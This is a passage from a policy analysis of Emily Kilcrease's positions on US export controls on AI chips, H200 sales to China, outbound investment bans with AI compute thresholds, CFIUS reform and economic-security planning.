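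BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule did not formally end until the remote-access rule of November 2026, so Kilcrease could still describe it as under review that April. By then the administration had turned to promoting American AI to allies through an export programme.

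### Selling chips to China for a share of the money

The policy on sales to China changed even faster. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and cleared them again that summer. The H20 was weaker than Nvidia's best products, but its fast memory access made it useful for running AI models at large scale. At a press conference in August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China, as Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025) reported.

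In December Trump approved the more powerful H200 for "approved customers" in China, this time for 25 per cent of revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. Two measures in January 2026 put this into effect. BIS issued a rule that allowed such sales case by case, and a day later Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. Janet Egan and James Sanders explain in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) why an import tariff applies to chips bound for China. The rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test each shipment, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first. Taxing the chips as imports may also be a way to avoid the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

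An order for 10,000 H200s would come to $300 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Nvidia would send the chips from Taiwan to the American laboratory, and the tariff would be $75 million if customs valued them at the sale price. If Nvidia absorbed the tariff, it would keep $225 million. If it added the tariff to the bill, the Chinese customer would pay $375 million, and the government would receive a fifth of that total. The H20 terms would have given the government $45 million on the same order.

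BIS also capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Egan and Sanders started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 per cent of them (1.7 million) to American customers, which would put the cap at 850,000. Including AMD's chip, China could buy computing power equal to almost 900,000 H200s, roughly twice what they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. They also doubted the safeguards, because a seller has to certify that no military-linked user will have access to the chips, but a Chinese company can pass them on or rent them out once they arrive.

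BIS soon approved sales on almost that scale. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that House records show licences for more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". All four Chinese companies that the House committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

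Beijing held up deliveries for longer than Washington did. James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that Beijing admitted the first H200s only in August 2026, for ByteDance and Tencent, and required each company to keep most of the chips Washington allowed it to buy outside mainland China. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). If the 25 per cent tariff applied to all of them at full value, the US government's share was $600 million. On 29 November the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington would tighten controls if chips had reached China improperly, and would apply stricter procedures to the next generation (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips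 Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026).

Kilcrease's documented criticism is about the easing of controls, not the government's share of the revenue. She was on holiday when the podcast she hosts with Gertz covered the 15 per cent deal (CNAS 2025). In April 2026 she wrote that the easing rests on a "flawed assumption" that the United States can return to a "run faster" strategy, in which American firms sell to China, spend the profits on research and so stay ahead. She thought the administration was dangerously playing down the risk of helping China build cutting-edge AI, and was confusing allies who had been ready to align more closely with Washington. She also noted that most of the reversals so far had been unilateral American decisions, shaped by domestic interests. If so, the United States gave up part of its technological advantage and often got nothing from Beijing in return.

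The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the opposite case in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025). It argues that every H200 sold to China takes money from a Chinese competitor and helps pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips also write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's alternative is slow and costly. Nvidia had newer chips than the H200, so China would not be getting the best. ITIF supports the sales but opposes the 25 per cent fee, because it takes money that chipmakers could spend on research.

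The software argument is good, because programmers' habits can outlast any particular chip. But the plan works only if Beijing lets its companies buy. ITIF itself reports that China told firms to stop buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington cleared the H20, and the slow, limited deliveries of 2026 fit the same pattern. The research argument has also weakened, since Nvidia now leaves Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast.

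ITIF has a stronger argument when it says that the United States could sell older chips without losing its lead. Egan and Sanders, who oppose the sales, concede that the gap will widen if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed. But they say the sales would still harm national security and that chipmakers will use them to push for permission to export better chips.

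### Export controls on a model

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, BIS sent Anthropic an order on 12 June that effectively forced it to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The company needed approval before giving foreigners access, including its own non-American staff, and it had no effective way to check its users' nationality. Officials believed that a way of bypassing the models' safeguards unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass was fairly simple and that other available models could do the same, Fortune (2026) reported.

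Kilcrease's arguments about access to American AI are mostly about chips and the machines that make them. Her criteria can still help judge this order, which does badly on two of them. If Anthropic was right about rival models, the government had no chokepoint, and Lawfare reported that it did not plan to restrict other models with similar capabilities. The order also treated users in allied countries the same as users in China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took it as a warning against relying too heavily on particular models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

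## Which investments would she restrict, and how would she organise the government?

Kilcrease would ban American investment in Chinese companies that make military equipment, advanced chips or the most powerful AI systems. She would make investors report a wider group of deals and leave most other American business in China alone. Much of this is now law. Her proposals for reorganising the agencies have progressed more slowly. In April 2026 she was still asking for the strategy and planning work she had proposed to the Senate two years earlier.

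### What investors bring besides money

Before 2025, the US government could forbid an American firm to sell an advanced chip to China while an American investor legally helped a Chinese company make a comparable one. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kilcrease (2023) compared export controls to a stool whose three legs are lists of products, users and uses, to which investment controls would add a fourth.

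Her concern is "smart money", her term for investment that brings expertise or contacts as well as cash. To run a chip factory at a profit, managers must handle complex supply chains, keep skilled workers and sell in a highly competitive market. American firms are good at this, and no export rule covers this expertise because it is not a technology. Venture capitalists also coach founders, introduce them to customers and lend a start-up their reputation.

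She worries much less about the money itself, because China has plenty of capital and other investors can easily replace a passive American shareholder. Her figures support this for direct investment, where the United States supplied less than $3 billion of the $181 billion that entered China in 2021. But *Statement for the Record* (Bauerle Danzman, 2024) described the United States as the main overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital, although the volume had fallen substantially.

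### From reviewing deals to banning them

Kilcrease worked out her first design with Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of investment policy at Indiana University, in the Atlantic Council's *Sand in the Silicon* (2022). They wanted controls that were narrow and clear to investors, did not overlap with existing tools, and were practical for the government to run and easy for allies to copy. They left human rights and supply chains to other policies. They pointed out that stopping a company from moving production to China does not make that production profitable at home.

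Their plan had two phases. In the first, lasting 12 to 18 months, investors would notify the government of any stake, active or passive, in a Chinese company whose products would fall under export controls if those products were American. The government would ban investment outright only in Chinese companies that made items covered by the US arms embargo. It would also expand the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list, a Treasury list of companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy or sell, to cover private stakes and more technologies. In the second phase, officials would review every "smart money" investment in Chinese chip companies and could block it or attach conditions. Reviews of AI investments would come later, partly because AI was harder to define than semiconductors.

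In April 2023 Kilcrease wanted case-by-case review of chip deals. By 30 January 2024 she had dropped that idea, telling the House Financial Services Committee that a "reverse CFIUS" would be cumbersome and unnecessary. She proposed flat bans on investment in three fields instead: arms-embargoed items, advanced chips with their equipment and software, and frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at the leading edge of research. Computing power would determine which AI systems the ban covered. Investors would still have to report a broader set of deals.

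Her only explanation for the change was that bans are clearer for investors and cheaper to administer. Her co-author, Bauerle Danzman, had already given a better reason in *Bauerle Danzman testifies to the Senate Banking Committee on examining outbound investment* (2023), the published text of a September 2022 appearance. She warned that an outbound review modelled on CFIUS might not work. CFIUS can demand technical information from the American company that a foreigner wants to buy, but an outbound reviewer would need it from a Chinese company, and Beijing could forbid that company to supply it.

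Kilcrease and her co-author, Bauerle Danzman, also differed over how to begin. Bauerle Danzman thought an executive order was probably a good first step, since it would leave room to experiment. Kilcrease wanted legislation, because a later president can cancel an order and because presidents had come to use emergency powers for problems that were not really emergencies. A statute would also force Congress to consider staff and money. The government eventually did both, starting with an executive order as Bauerle Danzman had suggested.

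President Biden signed the executive order in August 2023. In May 2024 Kilcrease told the US-China commission that it largely matched her recommendations but was much too weak on AI. It proposed to ban investment only in AI designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Since almost any AI system also has civilian uses, she expected the ban to cover no investments.

### Sanctions on named companies, or a wider ban

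Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee preferred to sanction particular Chinese companies. The best argument for their approach is that it gives investors certainty. An investor can check a name against a list in minutes, while finding out how a start-up in Hangzhou trained its model may take weeks and still produce no answer. Full blocking sanctions also cut a company off from the dollar, so they hurt it even if its investors are not American.

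Kilcrease replied that lists come too late, because officials must first find a company and document what it has done. Start-ups are hard to find, and a listed firm can keep operating through a shell company. She also wanted to save blocking sanctions for a real crisis. If Washington used them early, allies would probably not follow, and China would have more reason to build a financial system that avoids the dollar. She accepted lists as a supplement, so she wanted to expand the military-industrial list.

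Her reply is persuasive for start-ups but weaker for established companies. Huawei, for example, is well known, and in 2022 she and Bauerle Danzman were struck that Americans could still legally invest in it.

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, who sat on her May 2024 panel, has long argued for broader limits. He has stressed that most American investment in China is in stocks and bonds, which a rule aimed at venture capital and factories barely covers. The argument for including stocks and bonds is that money is interchangeable, so a company that raises cheap capital from American pension funds can spend it on research whether or not the funds offer advice.

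Kilcrease answers that China would replace the money. That is probably true for the country as a whole, but her proposals suggest that passive money matters in some cases. She would ban even passive stakes in companies that make arms-embargoed items. She also meant her expanded company list to deter early investors by making their shares harder to sell later, which works only if later buyers matter. She and Scissors differ mainly in how much ordinary investment they would give up to stop the dangerous part. She cited a Rhodium Group estimate that some early proposals would have caught 43 per cent of American investment flows to China.

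### What the Treasury rule covers

The Treasury's final rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans investment in advanced Chinese chips and requires investors to notify the Treasury of investment in less advanced ones. For AI, it sets the following tests, where "operations" are the calculations used to train the system.

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that is... | American investor |
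|---|---|
| designed only for, or intended by the company for, military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | May not invest |
| trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | May not invest |
| trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| outside the bans, but trained with more than 10²³ operations | Must notify |
| outside the bans, but intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Must notify |
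| outside the bans, but designed partly for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Must notify |

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy 8 per cent of a Hangzhou company that makes a customer-service chatbot. The company trained the chatbot's model, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 7 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The fund may invest, but it must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing the deal. If the company had used the same computing power to train a model mainly on DNA sequences, the fund could not invest.

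Suppose the fund prefers a Beijing laboratory that trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule bans the investment even if the laboratory sells only to hospitals.

The thresholds are easy to apply once the investor knows the figures, but they measure the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to its ability. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the model that rivalled American ones in 2025, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the same arithmetic took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. On that figure alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek after filing a form. Unless the Treasury lowers the thresholds, they will miss more companies like it as training becomes more efficient.

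The rule only partly follows Kilcrease's idea of smart money. It mostly exempts publicly traded shares, as she would, but it can cover a direct stake in a private company even if the investor gives no advice. This makes it broader than her principle and much easier to enforce, because officials can identify who owns shares more easily than who gave useful advice.

### What Congress has added

Congress put controls on outbound investment into law in December 2025, as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The new provisions, called the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, cover chips, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. They apply to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Treasury runs the programme and has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the regulations.

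Kilcrease got most of what she had asked for:

- a statute that no president can cancel alone;
- bans for the riskiest technologies and notification for others, with no deal-by-deal review;
- computing thresholds for AI, and a military-use test that no longer depends on exclusive use;
- the Treasury in charge, outside CFIUS;
- coverage of hypersonics and supercomputing, which she had told Congress to consider.

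She was one of many people urging these changes, so their adoption does not show that she caused them. Congress went further than she advised on sanctions. The act lets the president impose blocking sanctions on Chinese companies with significant defence or surveillance-technology business, the kind of sanction she wanted to keep in reserve.

### Chinese money in American start-ups

Kilcrease thinks CFIUS has worked well against obvious risks. New Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from $27 billion in 2016 to $294 million in 2021, and Kilcrease reported that Chinese companies were largely shut out of American semiconductors and aerospace. In 2023 she worried about AI start-ups. CFIUS's power to review small stakes in technology companies depends on export controls, and few of those cover AI models. Chinese venture investors had taken part in funding rounds worth more than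 $2 billion for American AI companies since the 2018 reform, though the data did not show how sensitive those companies were.

Her argument here is as much about who runs an AI company as about what it might leak. For example, a foreign investor who takes no technology could still discourage a start-up from adopting voluntary safety standards. Export controls cannot prevent that, but CFIUS could if it had jurisdiction.

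In 2023 she proposed that the Commerce Department create a category of technologies controlled only for investment purposes, for use against a handful of high-risk countries. By January 2024 she wanted CFIUS to write the list itself within a year. The later version is better suited to AI, because the officials who see the deals would decide which technologies matter. It also gives them more power to expand their own authority, a tendency she had already warned about.

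She thought CFIUS was taking on too much. It handled 229 notices in 2018 and 436 filings in 2021, including those on a new short form. Parties withdrew and refiled 63 cases in 2021, up from 8 in 2015. Some of the work concerned personal data, which American companies could sell abroad even without foreign investment. She called for privacy and data-security laws, closer cooperation with allies' screening agencies and more legal oversight of the conditions CFIUS imposes.

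President Trump took up some of the same complaints in his investment policy memorandum of February 2025. He promised faster approval for investors from allied countries and fewer open-ended conditions, and said he would work with Congress to widen the range of emerging technologies that CFIUS can address.

### A planning staff for economic conflict

In *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity*, her testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 18 January 2024, Kilcrease (2024) said that the government had many economic tools but no strategy for using them together. The Defense, Commerce and Treasury departments had each written, or were writing, their own strategies. She wanted a single strategy that described the economic relationship the United States sought with China and set measurable plans for achieving it.

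She used older chips as an example of what goes wrong without one. Export controls and subsidies for American factories each made sense, but together they pushed China towards making older chips, and no agency had prepared for the imports.

Kilcrease proposed full-time planners for the economic agencies, whose officials spend their days on the current crisis while military officers plan for wars that may never happen. The planners would work with the Pentagon and with allies. She also wanted offices at Commerce and the Treasury to measure what export controls and investment rules achieve and what they cost American companies. The Treasury already had such an office for sanctions. For novel measures such as the foreign direct product rule, the evaluators would check whether foreign factories were replacing American machines to escape US law.

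She thought the legal authority for export controls was largely sufficient, but that BIS lacked people and information. Its budget rose from about $133 million in 2012, adjusted for inflation, to $191 million in 2023, but much of the increase paid for duties unrelated to export controls. Licence applications also rose, from between 24,000 and 31,000 a year in 2014–15 to nearly 40,000 in 2020. She asked for more money, Chinese-language and technical experts, better intelligence support and regular reviews of the list of controlled technologies. She also suggested that BIS consider publishing more export data so that outsiders could test its claims.

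These are sensible proposals, but evaluation offices would not settle every dispute. An office inside Commerce would judge its own department's policies, and the companies with the best information about chips also have the most money at stake. Kilcrease recognised the second problem and wanted to balance industry's advice with that of independent analysts, which would bring in think tanks like her own.

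### Nine principles, and what they imply for AI chips

In her April 2026 doctrine, Kilcrease turns this call for planning into three strategic principles for any campaign of economic pressure. A theory of victory sets the goal, how pressure will help achieve it and how officials will know they have succeeded. A theory of failure sets the conditions for admitting that the campaign is not working. A theory of restraint defines what the United States will not do, for strategic, practical or moral reasons.

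The other six are operational:

- Overall economic leverage matters more than any single chokepoint.
- Adversaries can ruin a campaign as easily as allies can, so plans must account for both.
- The target will adapt.
- Officials should run pressure as a campaign and keep adjusting it.
- They should apply enough pressure to have a political effect, but not so much that it becomes counterproductive.
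- All of this takes money, staff and joint planning.

The principle about leverage seems to conflict with Kilcrease's own case studies, since in the full study she calls a true chokepoint the most critical factor in technology denial. The two claims can both be true if a chokepoint determines whether a control hurts at first, and overall leverage determines whether Washington can keep it in place once the target retaliates. China's rare-earth controls in 2025 are a good example of why overall leverage matters after retaliation.

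Kilcrease thinks the chip controls had clear and realistic goals, but those goals seem weaker when judged by her own definition of a theory of victory. Biden officials wanted as large a technological lead as possible, and nobody can say when a government has achieved that. A better goal would specify a gap in computing power or chipmaking, a date, and the Chinese military capability that the gap is meant to delay.

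She has not said what would count as failure for the chip controls, so the example here applies her test but is not her view. The controls could be judged to have failed if China gets more computing power in a year from American chips than from its own factories. Her CNAS colleagues' estimates imply Chinese production equal to roughly 450,000 H200s in 2026. The 879,000 chips that Washington approved for sale would probably have met the condition if Nvidia and AMD had delivered them all. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales, or about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, would not meet it. The count would also have to include smuggled and rented chips, and nobody has a reliable total for those.

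Kilcrease advises Washington to stay below the level that provokes a strong Chinese response. Washington has held back, but not by design. It paused the 50 per cent rule under Chinese pressure and let H200s go to China for commercial reasons. Under her doctrine, officials would have decided beforehand which controls they were willing to limit and which they would keep even if that meant losing rare earths for a while.
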